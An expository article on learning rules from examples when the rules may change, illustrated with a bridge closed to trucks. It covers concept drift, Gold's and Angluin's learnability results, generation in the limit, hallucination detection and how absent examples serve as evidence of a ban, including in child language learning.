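# Learning constraints that change over time: why past examples are a poor guide to current rules

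## What is a constraint, and what changes when it changes?

Constraint learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples what it must not do. The examples are mostly records of people who already know the rules. A warehouse robot might learn from human drivers which aisles to avoid, and a self-driving car might learn from motorway traffic how much distance to keep from other cars. Engineers use examples because such rules are hard to write down in full. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where a safe gap between cars is short in slow, dense traffic and long in bad weather. The methods it covers typically treat the constraint as fixed, and it lists constraints that vary over time as an open problem.

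Rules change, as when councils close roads or legislatures amend tax codes. Most of the vocabulary for describing such changes comes from separate research on concept drift, where the source of the data changes over time.

### Constraints, rewards and predictions

A constraint is a rule that forbids some actions in some situations, whatever reward they would bring. It can be written as a function c_t(s, a), which labels action a in situation s at time t as either permitted or forbidden. For example, suppose a city may close a bridge to trucks. If s is a truck at the junction before the bridge and a is driving across, c_t(s, a) is "forbidden" when the bridge is closed to trucks at time t and "permitted" otherwise.

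Engineers often express a constraint as a numerical function. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) require a function c of the situation and the action to stay at or below zero at every step, and they keep the reward in a separate function. If the bridge has a weight limit of 20 tonnes, c is the truck's weight in tonnes minus 20, and the truck breaks the limit when c is positive.

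Keeping the two functions separate matters because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty but not a ban. Liu and colleagues give a small example. The shortest path to a goal runs through a certain spot and earns 10, while the next shortest avoids the spot and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer path. A learner can explain this by supposing that the spot is off limits, or that it carries a penalty of slightly more than 1, say 1.5. Both explanations reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. But if the detour earns only 8 in a new place, the learner that inferred a penalty values the short path at 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and goes through the spot, while the learner that inferred a ban still takes the detour.

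Looser constraints, which Liu and colleagues call soft, cap the expected cost of a whole way of behaving, so they allow an occasional high-cost action. For example, the city might let each haulier use the bridge on at most 5 percent of its trips. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a class of problems that includes constrained ones, and shows that a reward function fixed over time cannot express the goals of this class. If every trip is alike and each crossing has a fixed price, a profit-maximising haulier will either cross on every trip, cross on none, or be indifferent, so the price alone does not hold it to 5 percent. The bridge rules below are all hard bans. A large enough penalty can imitate a hard ban in any one environment, but as the example of the two paths shows, the same penalty may be too small in the next.

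A constraint also differs from an ordinary prediction target in that it strongly influences which examples the learner sees. The species of a flower has little effect on which photographs reach the learner, but people who know that a bridge is closed drive somewhere else, so the rule has already shaped the record of trips from which the learner is trying to recover it. Behavior is also only a rough guide to what people are allowed to do. The prediction that trucks will rarely cross a bridge can be equally accurate whether the bridge is closed or is open but leads nowhere useful.

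### Rule change and input change

A case x is a situation together with an action, and y is the verdict on it. P(x) describes how often each case comes up, and P(y|x) is the probability of each verdict given the case. For a clear rule, P(y|x) is always 0 or 1, but vague wording or patchy enforcement can put it somewhere in between.

A *rule change* is a change in P(y|x). Between times t and u, at least one case gets a different verdict:

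P_t(y|x) ≠ P_u(y|x) for some x.

An *input change* is a change in P(x) while the rule stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of both a rule change and an input change. When tax law changes, the attributes that make a taxpayer compliant change too, so an identical return can pass one year and fail the next. When the customer base of a business changes in age or income, the relationship between a customer's attributes and what the business wants to predict about them may stay the same.

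Input changes and rule changes often happen together. If a quarry opens near the bridge, more heavy trucks arrive at the junction, which is an input change. If the city responds by closing the bridge to trucks, that is a rule change. A learner that uses only totals will find it hard to separate the two.

When only the inputs change, old examples all remain correct, though the learner may have too few of the cases that have become common. When the rule changes, some old examples no longer match the current rule. For example, a record may correctly show that a truck crossed legally last spring, even though the same crossing would be illegal today.

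Papers name these changes inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. The drift literature mostly calls a change in P(y|x) *real drift* and a change in P(x) *virtual drift*, but a table in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) also lists "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "population drift" for a change in P(y|x). *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) instead defines real drift as a change in P(x|y). *Distribution shift* covers any difference between the distribution that produced the training examples and the one met in use, including both rule changes and input changes.

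A rule that mentions time can be mistaken for a rule that changes. "No trucks between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m." is a single rule, and it does not change at 10 p.m. *Learning from Data Streams* uses "drift" only for unforeseeable change, so it treats hot summers and cool winters as part of the concept. Webb and colleagues count the seasons as cyclical drift. Most of this disagreement is resolved by specifying what the learner can observe. The night ban is stationary, meaning that it is the same function at all times, if the situation s includes the time of day; otherwise it looks like a rule that changes twice a day. Many of the dynamic constraints that Liu and colleagues describe, such as a safe distance that depends on speed and weather, are likewise fixed rules with inputs the learner has left out. A real rule change could not have been predicted from any description of the situation, unless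 that description included an announcement of the change.

### The forms a rule change takes

Every change to a hard rule forbids some cases that were permitted, permits some that were forbidden, or does both.

- A new ban forbids what was permitted: the city closes the bridge to trucks.
- A repeal does the reverse, and trucks may cross again.
- A moved threshold changes the verdict only in a band. If the limit drops from 20 tonnes to 18, trucks between 18 and 20 tonnes lose the right to cross and nobody else notices anything.
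- A new exception changes the verdict for a small group. Fire engines may use the closed bridge, or tankers may not use the open one.
- The return of an old rule brings back a function c that was in force before, as when the city closes the bridge every time an inspection finds cracks.

Moved thresholds and exceptions are examples of what Webb and colleagues call subconcept drift, in which the verdict changes for only part of the range of cases. Their example is a new form of fraud, which changes the verdict for one type of transaction but not for older types. The size of the affected part matters a lot to a learner. If 3 trucks in 100 weigh between 18 and 20 tonnes, the other 97 are consistent with both the old limit and the new one.

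Discarded examples become useful again only when a change brings back an old rule. Examples from before the last change may then match the current rule better than examples from last week.

Changes also differ in pace. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) distinguish abrupt drift, where one distribution suddenly replaces another, from gradual drift, where the two coexist for a while and observations come increasingly from the new one. A legal rule normally changes abruptly, at a definite change point, but behaviour under it may change gradually. Some drivers read the closure notice on the day and others hear of it a month later, so an abrupt rule change can look gradual to anyone who watches only the traffic.

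### The bridge in numbers

In the bridge example, if the bridge is open to trucks, each truck trip uses it with probability q = 0.1. This *use rate* is well below 1 because most trucks are going somewhere else. If the bridge is closed to trucks, each trip still uses it with probability ε = 0.001. This *violation rate* covers drivers who miss the sign or ignore it. Trips are independent, and the numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

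In 1,000 truck trips, we therefore expect 100 crossings if the bridge is open and 1 if it is closed. Constraint learning commonly assumes that experts never do anything forbidden, in which case a single crossing would prove that the bridge was open at the time. Here the violation rate is ε = 0.001, so a crossing is strong evidence that the bridge was open, but not proof.

### What a learner may see

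How much a learner can find out about the rule depends on the kind of data it gets. Four kinds cover most cases in the literature, and they differ in whether the rule influences the data at all. The last row of the table assumes that a penalty follows every violation.

| What the learner sees | On the bridge | Does the rule affect the data? | Rule changes that can leave a trace | Rule changes that leave none |
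|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations: actions of people assumed to respect the rule | Routes that truck drivers take | Yes, through what people choose to do | Both directions. After a ban or a lowered limit, crossings thin out. After a repeal, a raised limit or a new permission, crossings appear | Changes to actions that nobody would take anyway |
| Labelled cases: a case with its verdict | "18-tonne truck, bridge: forbidden" | Yes, through the verdict | All forms, if a case labelled after the change falls where the old and new rules disagree | Changes that touch none of the labelled cases |
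| Unlabelled inputs: situations that arise whatever the rule is | Weights of trucks leaving a depot | No | None | All forms. Only input changes show |
| Outcomes of the learner's own actions | The learner sends a truck across and is fined, or is not | Yes, but only for actions it takes | New bans, lowered limits and withdrawn permissions that hit something the learner still does | Repeals, raised limits and new permissions for anything the learner avoids |

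Labelled cases are the most informative and usually the scarcest. They may also arrive late, and Cerqueira and colleagues point out that long delays make it impractical for a learner to detect change by monitoring its own error rate. Labelled cases can be positive examples, which show something the rule permits, or negative examples, which show something it forbids. Demonstrations provide almost no negative examples.

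For unlabelled inputs, the table agrees with the drift literature. Cerqueira and colleagues write that a learner can detect a change in P(x) without labels but typically needs them to detect a change in P(y|x). In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) state more flatly that only virtual drift has to be considered when there are no labels. If the distribution of truck weights leaving the depot is the same before and after the city closes the bridge, no analysis of the weights alone can detect the closure.

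Demonstrations look like an exception to this. Nobody writes "permitted" on a truck's route, but the route carries a trace of the rule because it is part of the case x and the driver chose it with the rule in mind. A change in P(y|x) therefore causes a change in P(x), which a learner can observe without labels. However, a drop in crossings could result from a rule change or from a new motorway that draws the trucks away, and the learner cannot tell which from the traffic count alone. Whether unlabelled data belongs in the first row or the third can depend on how the people behind it respond to the rule. If hauliers buy lighter trucks after the city lowers the limit, the weights at the depot have become a kind of demonstration.

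The first and last rows have opposite weaknesses. Demonstrations reveal a repeal sooner than a ban. Once drivers know that the bridge has reopened, the first crossing comes after 10 trips on average, but a ban can be inferred only from an absence of crossings, which takes longer to notice. A learner that relies on its own actions discovers a new ban by violating it the next time it tries to cross, but it may never discover a repeal, because it has stopped trying. This is called *one-sided feedback*. The learner gets no information from actions it avoids, so some changes stay undetectable for as long as it avoids them. Learning by trial is also a problem where violations do harm. Zhang and colleagues say they work only from demonstrations that satisfy the constraint because methods that explore may break the rule during training.

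Learning a constraint from past behaviour is difficult for two reasons. First, forbidden actions are rarely seen, so the learner has to infer the ban from their absence, and many different rules may fit the permitted examples. Second, old examples may reflect a rule that has since changed. Suppose a log holds 1,000 truck trips, 900 from before the city closed the bridge and 100 from after. The expected number of crossings is 90 before the closure and 0.1 after it. A stationary learner, which assumes that the same rule applied to every trip, finds that about 9 percent of trips use the bridge and infers that it is open.

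## Can a learner work out what is forbidden from permitted examples alone?

Suppose a truck can leave the junction by four routes: the bridge, the tunnel, the ring road and the ferry. The city has closed the bridge to trucks and left the other three open. A learner knows only that the rule permits some set of these routes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidate rules, including the one that permits nothing. It watches drivers who never break the rule, so the violation rate ε is 0 for now. It ignores how often they take each route.

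Each trip eliminates every candidate that forbids the route taken. A trip through the tunnel leaves 8 candidates, a trip round the ring road then leaves 4, and a ferry crossing leaves 2. The remaining two are the true rule and the rule that permits all four routes. Further trips can't show which of them is the true rule, because the looser rule permits everything that the true rule permits.

The *superset problem* is that permitted examples never show a learner that it permits too much. A learner that wrongly forbids the ferry discovers its mistake when the first truck boards it, but no permitted example will correct one that wrongly permits the bridge, and that mistake leads it to break the rule.

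One remedy is to choose the strictest rule that fits the examples. With four routes, this works once all three open routes have appeared, but the learner cannot tell when that has happened. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with two candidates: the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A learner that guesses "even length" until an odd-length string appears will eventually be right whichever candidate is true. But no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess, since any number of even-length strings fits both candidates. Similarly, a learner can assume that the bridge is closed until a truck crosses it. When the list of candidates is infinite, even guaranteeing that the learner will eventually be right may be impossible.

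### Gold's theorem

Most of the theory uses a model from E. Mark Gold's paper *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). A language in Gold's sense is a set of strings, so the model also applies to the set of cases that a rule permits. An adversary picks a set K from a list of candidates that the learner also has, then shows the members of K one at a time, in any order and with any repeats, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner names a candidate without being told whether it is right. The learner *identifies K in the limit* if, from some point on, it names K every time.

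Gold proved that no learner can do this for every candidate on a list that contains all the finite sets and one infinite set. For example, suppose trucks carry permit numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The city either admits a finite list of numbers to the bridge or admits them all. Take any learner that can identify every finite list. The adversary defeats it as follows:

1. Show truck 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}. It must do so eventually, because an endless stream of truck 1 is a legitimate presentation of the list {1}.
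2. Show truck 2 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1, 2}, which it must do for the same reason.
3. Continue with truck 3, truck 4 and so on, moving to a new number each time the learner catches up.

The resulting stream contains every permit number, so it is a valid presentation of the rule that admits all trucks. But the learner keeps changing its guess to a longer finite list and never settles on that rule. A learner that guessed "all trucks" from the start would get this rule right, but it would be wrong whenever the true rule was a finite list, and it could not discover the error from permitted examples.

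The proof also works when every candidate is infinite. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version, the candidates are infinite arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, some running upwards from a starting point and others running in both directions. The adversary waits for the learner to name a starting point, then shows a number below it. Identification also fails for the regular languages, a simple family that finite automata can produce.

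### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a list of candidates is identifiable exactly when every candidate L has a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of members of L such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared, no candidate stricter than L fits the examples.

A learner can use Angluin's condition by naming the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Suppose a candidate L is too permissive, so that the true set K is a proper subset of L. Angluin's condition rules out K containing all of L's tell-tale T, so some member of T never appears and the learner never names L. Any other wrong candidate lacks some member of K, so the learner rejects it when that member appears.

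Weight limits meet the condition. Suppose trucks weigh a whole number of tonnes and the candidate limits are "up to 1 tonne", "up to 2 tonnes" and so on. One 20-tonne truck is then a tell-tale for the 20-tonne limit, because every stricter limit would have forbidden it. The learner guesses that the limit is the weight of the heaviest truck it has seen.

The condition fails if "no limit" is also a candidate. For any finite set of trucks, a limit equal to the heaviest truck's weight permits them all but is stricter than no limit, so "no limit" has no tell-tale. A learner that knows the bridge has a weight limit can find it, but no learner can succeed in every case if the bridge may also be unrestricted.

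### What negative examples add

One negative example, a truck on the bridge labelled "forbidden", is enough to solve the four-route problem. Gold also studied a setting in which every possible case eventually appears with a label saying whether it belongs to K. The learner names the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate disagrees with K about some case, so it is ruled out when the label for that case appears. This works for any *countable* list, meaning one whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

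To rule out a candidate rule that permits too much, the learner needs only one label, on a case that the candidate permits and the true rule forbids. Labels on other cases don't correct that mistake, so a learner that sees a thousand reports of fines in the tunnel still can't tell whether the bridge is closed.

### Staying within a rule without knowing it

A learner that only has to obey a rule may not need to identify it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's adversary but change the task. After each example, the learner outputs an item, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every item it outputs belongs to K and has not already appeared as an example. They call this *generation in the limit* and prove that it is possible for every countable list of infinite sets, including lists for which no learner can always identify K.

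In the arithmetic progression example, every progression that contains 6 and 10 also contains 14, 18, 22 and so on. Once the learner has seen 6 and 10, it can safely output any of these later numbers, even though it never finds out where the progression starts.

For other lists, the candidates that fit the examples may share no other members. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method handles these lists too. At step t, the learner looks at the first t candidates and discards any that lack an observed example. A surviving candidate is *critical* if it is a subset of every survivor before it on the list. The learner then outputs a new member of the last critical candidate.

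To see why this works, suppose K is the 50th candidate, though the learner doesn't know this. Each of the 49 before it either contains all of K or lacks some member of K, and those that lack a member eventually drop out. From then on, K is a subset of every remaining candidate before it, so K is critical. Any later critical candidate must be a subset of K. The learner is therefore drawing from K or one of its subsets, so its outputs are permitted.

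Such a learner eventually stops breaking the rule without ever knowing what the rule is. It may break the rule many times before then, and it gets no signal when it has stopped, since "correctness is never confirmed" (*Why Code, Why Now*, 2026).

Generating an item also differs from acting in the world. Kleinberg and Mullainathan let the learner choose any member of K, whereas a driver must choose an action permitted for the truck and the junction in front of them. They do extend their result to a setting where the adversary supplies a prompt that the learner must complete, which is closer to the driver's position.

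### The price in breadth

The learner may end up using only a small part of what the rule permits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their method can narrow to ever thinner subsets of K. A self-driving car that has seen other cars keep a gap of 40 metres can comply with any minimum-gap rule by always leaving more than 40 metres, but it will be of little use in slow traffic.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, asked when a learner can avoid this loss. They let the learner output a whole set at each step and defined *exact breadth* as eventually producing every unseen member of K and nothing else. A learner can achieve this only for identifiable lists, because a set of outputs that covers exactly K cannot also cover exactly another candidate, so it shows which candidate is true.

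A learner that is allowed to miss finitely many members needs only a weaker form of Angluin's condition, but the regular languages fail even that. If the learner must eventually stop changing its set of outputs, the list still has to be identifiable. This matters for anyone who wants to learn a rule once and deploy it unchanged.

More recent work measures what share of K the learner covers. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, build on a result by Kleinberg and Wei. If the examples cover a fraction α of K, a learner can cover at least α/2 of K while making only finitely many mistakes, so complete examples guarantee at least half. This assumes that the learner may never repeat an example. Strauss and colleagues show that if any fixed share of its outputs may be repeats, the guarantee rises to α, which means full coverage when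 the examples are complete.

This helps constraint learning, where repeating a permitted action is usually harmless. A truck that follows a route other trucks have taken legally is obeying the rule, as long as neither the rule nor the relevant circumstances have changed. Situations that do not appear in the record are harder to judge.

Strauss and colleagues also consider learners that never stop making mistakes but make them less and less often. When the examples reveal almost nothing, such a learner can approach full coverage, while the guarantee for a learner that eventually stops making mistakes approaches zero. A learner that errs at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes only 19 mistakes in its first million steps. That might be acceptable for a chatbot's factual slips or for a soft limit on bridge use, but it would not satisfy a hard ban, because the violations go on forever.

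### Checking whether someone else obeys the rule

An inspector might want to know whether a haulier ever breaks the rule. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a problem of this form in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. K is the set of true statements, and G is the set of statements a language model can produce. A detector sees the members of K one by one and can test whether any statement is in G. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether G contains anything outside K.

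With correct examples only, detection is possible exactly when the list of candidates is identifiable. Identifiability is enough because a learner that can identify K can compare more and more statements in G with its current guess.

For the other direction, Karbasi and colleagues use a detector to build an identifier. They treat each candidate as a language model's output and run the detector on it to check for hallucination. Candidates that lack a member of K eventually conflict with the examples, and the detector eventually flags candidates that contain K and something more. The first candidate to pass both tests is therefore eventually K. A detector would thus solve the superset problem, so it cannot exist where that problem is unsolvable.

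The paper's example of an impossible case is mistaken, though this does not affect the theorem. The candidates in its list are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on. The set {6} is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, since any candidate that contains 6 contains all the multiples of 6. The same argument works for every other number, so the list is identifiable and detection is possible.

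Detection becomes possible for every countable list when errors are labelled. Until the detector sees a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce, it reports that the model does not hallucinate. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback. The support is limited because the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a label, while human reviewers label only a tiny fraction of them. In the haulier example, the inspector needs to know that a particular trip was forbidden and that the haulier would make it.

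So under Gold's assumptions, a learner can come to always obey a rule, but an observer with the same permitted examples may not be able to verify that it does.

### When an example may turn out to be forbidden

All the positive results on generation so far rely on the examples being permitted. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, drop this assumption. Their model has the following parts:

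- There are two countable lists of infinite sets. The adversary secretly picks a target set K from one and a harmful set H from the other.
- At each step the adversary shows one item, labelled 1 if it comes from K and 0 if it comes from H. Every member of each set appears eventually.
- The two sets may overlap, so an item with label 1 may later appear with label 0.
- The learner gets no feedback on its outputs. If infinitely many items are in K but not in H, it must eventually output only new items of this kind.
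- If only finitely many such items exist, or none, it must eventually output a special symbol meaning that it has nothing safe to offer.

They prove that no learner can succeed on all such lists, even with an oracle that reports whether one given set has any members outside another. Suppose, for example, that the routes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all are useful, so K contains every route. The city bans every even-numbered route. It also bans either the odd-numbered routes up to some limit or every odd-numbered route.

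The adversary reveals bans on even routes until the learner picks an odd route that is not yet banned. It then reveals bans on every odd route up to and including that one, and waits for the learner to pick another. If the learner ever stops picking odd routes, the adversary stops adding bans, and the learner has given up while safe routes remain. If the learner never stops, every route is eventually banned, so it should have stopped. The oracle does not help, because the learner does not know which ban is in force. This is Gold's argument, except that the learner now confuses a long list of bans with a total ban.

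Generation gets harder when the learner also sees harmful items because the labels have changed meaning. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, an example proves that an item is permitted, but here label 1 means only that the item is in K, and the harmful label may come later. The items with label 0 do not solve this problem. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that identifying the safe set is also impossible, and they explain that the learner gets only some of the negative examples because items in neither K nor H never appear.

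They also claim that safe generation is at least as hard as identification, but their proof has a gap. They use a safe generator to work out which candidates contain which, put the smaller ones first, and then name the first that fits. But for the arithmetic progressions, simple arithmetic shows which candidates contain which, and identification is still impossible. The method fails because new, smaller candidates can keep entering the front of the list forever. The argument about growing bans proves directly that safe generation is impossible, so that result does not depend on this proof.

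Safe generation becomes possible, however, when every pairing of a target set with a harmful set leaves infinitely many safe items. In practice, a learner is better off if it has an action that is certain to stay permitted, such as parking the truck.

### How much of this applies outside the theory?

Real drivers do not choose their trips to mislead a learner, but Karbasi and colleagues note that their results apply to randomly generated data as well as to examples chosen by an adversary. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their results in the same way. In the four-route example, random trips are no better than malicious ones at separating the true rule from the looser one, because both rules allow every legal trip. It can help to know how often drivers would use the bridge if it were open, since a long period without bridge trips is then evidence of a ban.

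Assuming an infinite list of candidates is a more serious idealisation. Real trucks have a maximum weight and real junctions have a few exits, and every finite list of candidates is identifiable, so strictly speaking Gold's theorem does not apply to a real bridge. A practical problem remains, because even with two candidates, no fixed number of permitted examples guarantees that the learner has the right one. Generation is easier in this respect too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite list of infinite sets, there is a fixed number of distinct examples after which the learner can produce valid new items indefinitely.

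The results for infinite lists assume unlimited time. If a task is impossible even with endless examples, a larger dataset won't make it possible, but a guarantee of eventual success may be of little use. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that the time a learner needs can depend on both the true set and the order of the examples. Anastasopoulos and colleagues report that Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Generation* that even simple classes can require more examples than any computable bound.

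Gold's model assumes that every permitted case eventually appears, which in this respect makes learning easier than it is in practice. Real drivers never take some permitted routes because they lead nowhere useful. A learner that sticks to the strictest rule that fits its examples will keep treating those routes as forbidden. This does little harm if nobody needs them, but a diversion could suddenly make one of them important.

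The theorems also assume that K never changes and that no example breaks the rule. If the record contains even one crossing from before the bridge closed, or one illegal crossing since, the current rule no longer fits the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner would then permanently discard the correct rule.

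## When does the absence of an action count as evidence of a ban?

The learner in the four-route example ignored how often drivers take each route. If a learner knows how often trucks would cross an open bridge, it can treat a long run of trips without a crossing as *indirect negative evidence*, meaning the absence of an action that it would expect to see if the rule permitted it. The calculations below assume that the rule stays the same while the learner watches.

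### Counting trips without a crossing

A truck trip avoids the bridge with probability 1 − ε if the bridge is closed and 1 − q if it is open. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a ban by the ratio of these two numbers for each such trip. After n independent trips with no crossing,

odds of a ban = prior odds × ((1 − ε)/(1 − q))ⁿ.

Suppose the learner starts by giving a ban a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the learner needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 171. With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.1, each trip multiplies them by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, so 50 trips are enough. If only 1 truck in 100 would use the open bridge, each trip multiplies the odds by about 1.009, and the learner needs about 570 trips.

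| Use rate q if the bridge is open | Trips without a crossing needed to go from 10% to 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 569 |
| 0.002 | 5,134 |
| 0.001 (equal to the violation rate) | No number is enough |

At low use rates, the answer is roughly 5.1/(q − ε). A ban on something people rarely want to do is therefore very hard to detect from their behaviour. If the city banned trucks from towing boats over the bridge, years of traffic records might look the same with or without the ban.

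The prior matters much less than the use rate. At q = 0.1, a learner that starts with a 1% probability of a ban instead of 10% needs 73 trips without a crossing, instead of 50, to reach 95%. A single crossing multiplies the odds of a ban by ε/q = 0.01. If a truck crosses after 50 trips without a crossing, the probability of a ban falls from 95% to about 17%, and it takes about 44 more trips without a crossing to return to 95%.

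All of this assumes that the learner has the right value of q. Suppose it believes q is 0.1, but the bridge is open and the true rate is 0.01. The chance that 50 trips in a row avoid the bridge is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the learner will probably end up 95% sure of a ban that doesn't exist. A more cautious learner might treat the two rates as equally likely. Because the bridge may just be unpopular, the same 50 trips raise this learner's probability of a ban from 10% to only 26%, and it needs about 490 such trips to reach 95%.

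### The size principle

Psychologists use the same reasoning to explain how people generalise from a few examples. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) presents a Bayesian account in which narrower hypotheses gain more support from each example that fits them, an effect called the *size principle*. If examples come at random from a set of |h| permitted cases, each has probability 1/|h|, and n examples together have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ.

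Suppose drivers choose at random among the routes open to them. Each observed trip then had a probability of 1/3 if the bridge is forbidden and 1/4 if all four routes are permitted. Each trip therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 4/3, and 18 trips raise the learner's probability of a ban from 10% to 95%. This is the formula for absence again, with q = 1/4 and ε = 0. The permissive rule becomes less likely because it assigns probability to bridge crossings that don't happen.

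Xu and Tenenbaum applied the principle to word learning in 2007. A child who hears "dog" used only for dogs has reason to think it doesn't mean "animal", even though every example fits that meaning. If it did, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody had used it for a cat.

Counting the options is only a shortcut, since drivers do not choose at random. If only 1% of them would take the bridge when it is open, each trip that avoids it multiplies the odds of a ban by about 1.01, not 4/3, however few routes there are. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the size principle more often when they know that the examples come from the category in question, but even then not consistently.

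### How the examples reached the learner

Fernbach's condition matters because absence is informative only if the rule influenced which examples the learner saw. *Strong sampling* draws examples from the permitted cases, as when drivers choose legal routes. *Weak sampling* picks cases without regard to the rule and then reports whether each is permitted. Suppose a clerk pulls 50 cases from a file and marks each one "permitted" or "forbidden", and none of them involves the bridge. The clerk would have pulled the same cases whatever the rule was, so the bridge's absence doesn't change the odds of a ban. Fifty driver trips that avoid the bridge would have raised those odds by a factor of 185.

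*Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) tested whether people make this distinction. In the first experiment, 22 adults learned an invented language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order and never in a second order, which two of the other three verbs allowed. Everyone saw the same sentences and found out which were grammatical. Half learned that an adult speaker of the language had produced the grammatical sentences and a child the ungrammatical ones. The other half guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then saw the answer.

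The participants who were listening to a speaker overwhelmingly judged the missing combination ungrammatical, while most of those who were guessing accepted it. The same difference appeared in two further experiments, one with more flexible verbs and one with contractions. The guessers in the first experiment had learned that the combination was rare, even though most didn't conclude that it was wrong. When they had to produce sentences with that verb, they used the missing order only 20% of the time, which was not significantly different from the other group.

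One reason for caution is that the participants who heard a speaker were stricter in general. When they had heard a verb in two orders, they accepted it in those orders only about 70% of the time, while the guessers did so 100% of the time. The participants who heard a speaker had also seen sentences marked as ungrammatical. The difference remained in a follow-up without those sentences, but was only marginally significant. Hsu and Griffiths did not test children.

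### How children stop overgeneralising

Child language is the oldest test case for indirect negative evidence. English-speaking children who hear "Dad boiled the water" may then say "Mom laughed the baby". They eventually stop, even though caregivers rarely correct such errors systematically, as Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) note in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*.

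This is the superset problem that Gold's theorem made precise, and some linguists concluded that children must be born with the restrictions. The problem is part of a broader argument that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from what they hear. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* calls that broader argument the most famous and most powerful one for an innate grammar.

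However, innate knowledge can't explain every restriction, so children must learn at least some from experience. English allows "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing", but not "I enjoy to sing". *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) argues that no innate principle could account for such an arbitrary difference between two verbs.

Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) explain how a learner could infer a restriction from the absence of sentences that break it in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*. Their learner looks for the shortest total description of what it has heard, which consists of a grammar plus the sentences encoded with the grammar's help. A sentence to which the grammar gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Adding a restriction makes the grammar longer, but it moves probability from sentences that never occur to sentences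 that do, so the sentences the learner hears take fewer bits to encode. With enough input, this saves more bits than the restriction adds to the grammar.

Suppose stating the bridge ban takes 10 extra bits. At q = 0.1, the ban shortens the description of each trip without a crossing by log₂(0.999/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, so the savings offset the extra 10 bits after 67 trips. At q = 0.01, that takes 766 trips. This is the Bayesian calculation in another form, with prior odds of 2¹⁰ to 1 against the ban and a learner that switches when the odds become even.

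Chater and Vitányi had proved in 2007 that an ideal learner of this kind overgeneralises only to a limited extent. Let Δ_j be the probability that the learner's guess for the j-th word is ungrammatical. Over an endless text, the expected values of Δ_j satisfy

Σ E[Δ_j] ≤ K(μ)/ln 2,

where μ is the process that generates the text and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the expected number of ungrammatical guesses is at most about 1,443. Since the total is finite, the expected error rate must fall towards zero.

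The theorem requires that a computable random process generate the text, which Hsu and colleagues regard as a mild assumption. It also requires the text to contain only grammatical sentences, but real speech includes ungrammatical ones. The theorem applies to an ideal learner whose predictions no computer can calculate exactly, and Hsu and colleagues leave open how much of the result holds for a real learner that approximates those predictions.

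A more practical version compares two grammars that differ in a single restriction, and uses large collections of English to estimate how long a learner would need to prefer the stricter one. Hsu and Chater's 2010 estimates ranged from a few months to more than a lifetime. The time depends on how complicated the restriction is, how often the relevant context comes up, and how likely speakers would be to use the forbidden form there if it were allowed. The last two together correspond to the use rate q. In a later test of 15 constructions, 200 native speakers rejected the forbidden form more firmly where the estimated learning time was shorter (r = 0.67). If a restriction would take more than a lifetime to learn this way, people who follow it must have got it from somewhere else.

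### Harmless and suspicious absences

Most permitted sentences are also missing from what a child has heard, because a language has infinitely many. Vitányi and Chater acknowledge that it is not obvious how a child could tell which absences suggest a ban. In response, they give an algorithm that, unlike the ideal simplicity learner, a computer could run. If the examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution that meets certain computability conditions, the algorithm will, with probability 1, eventually settle on exactly that distribution.

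This is consistent with the impossibility results for Gold's model, where a candidate rule specifies only what is permitted. Here each candidate also specifies how often each form should appear, so a missing form can count against that candidate.

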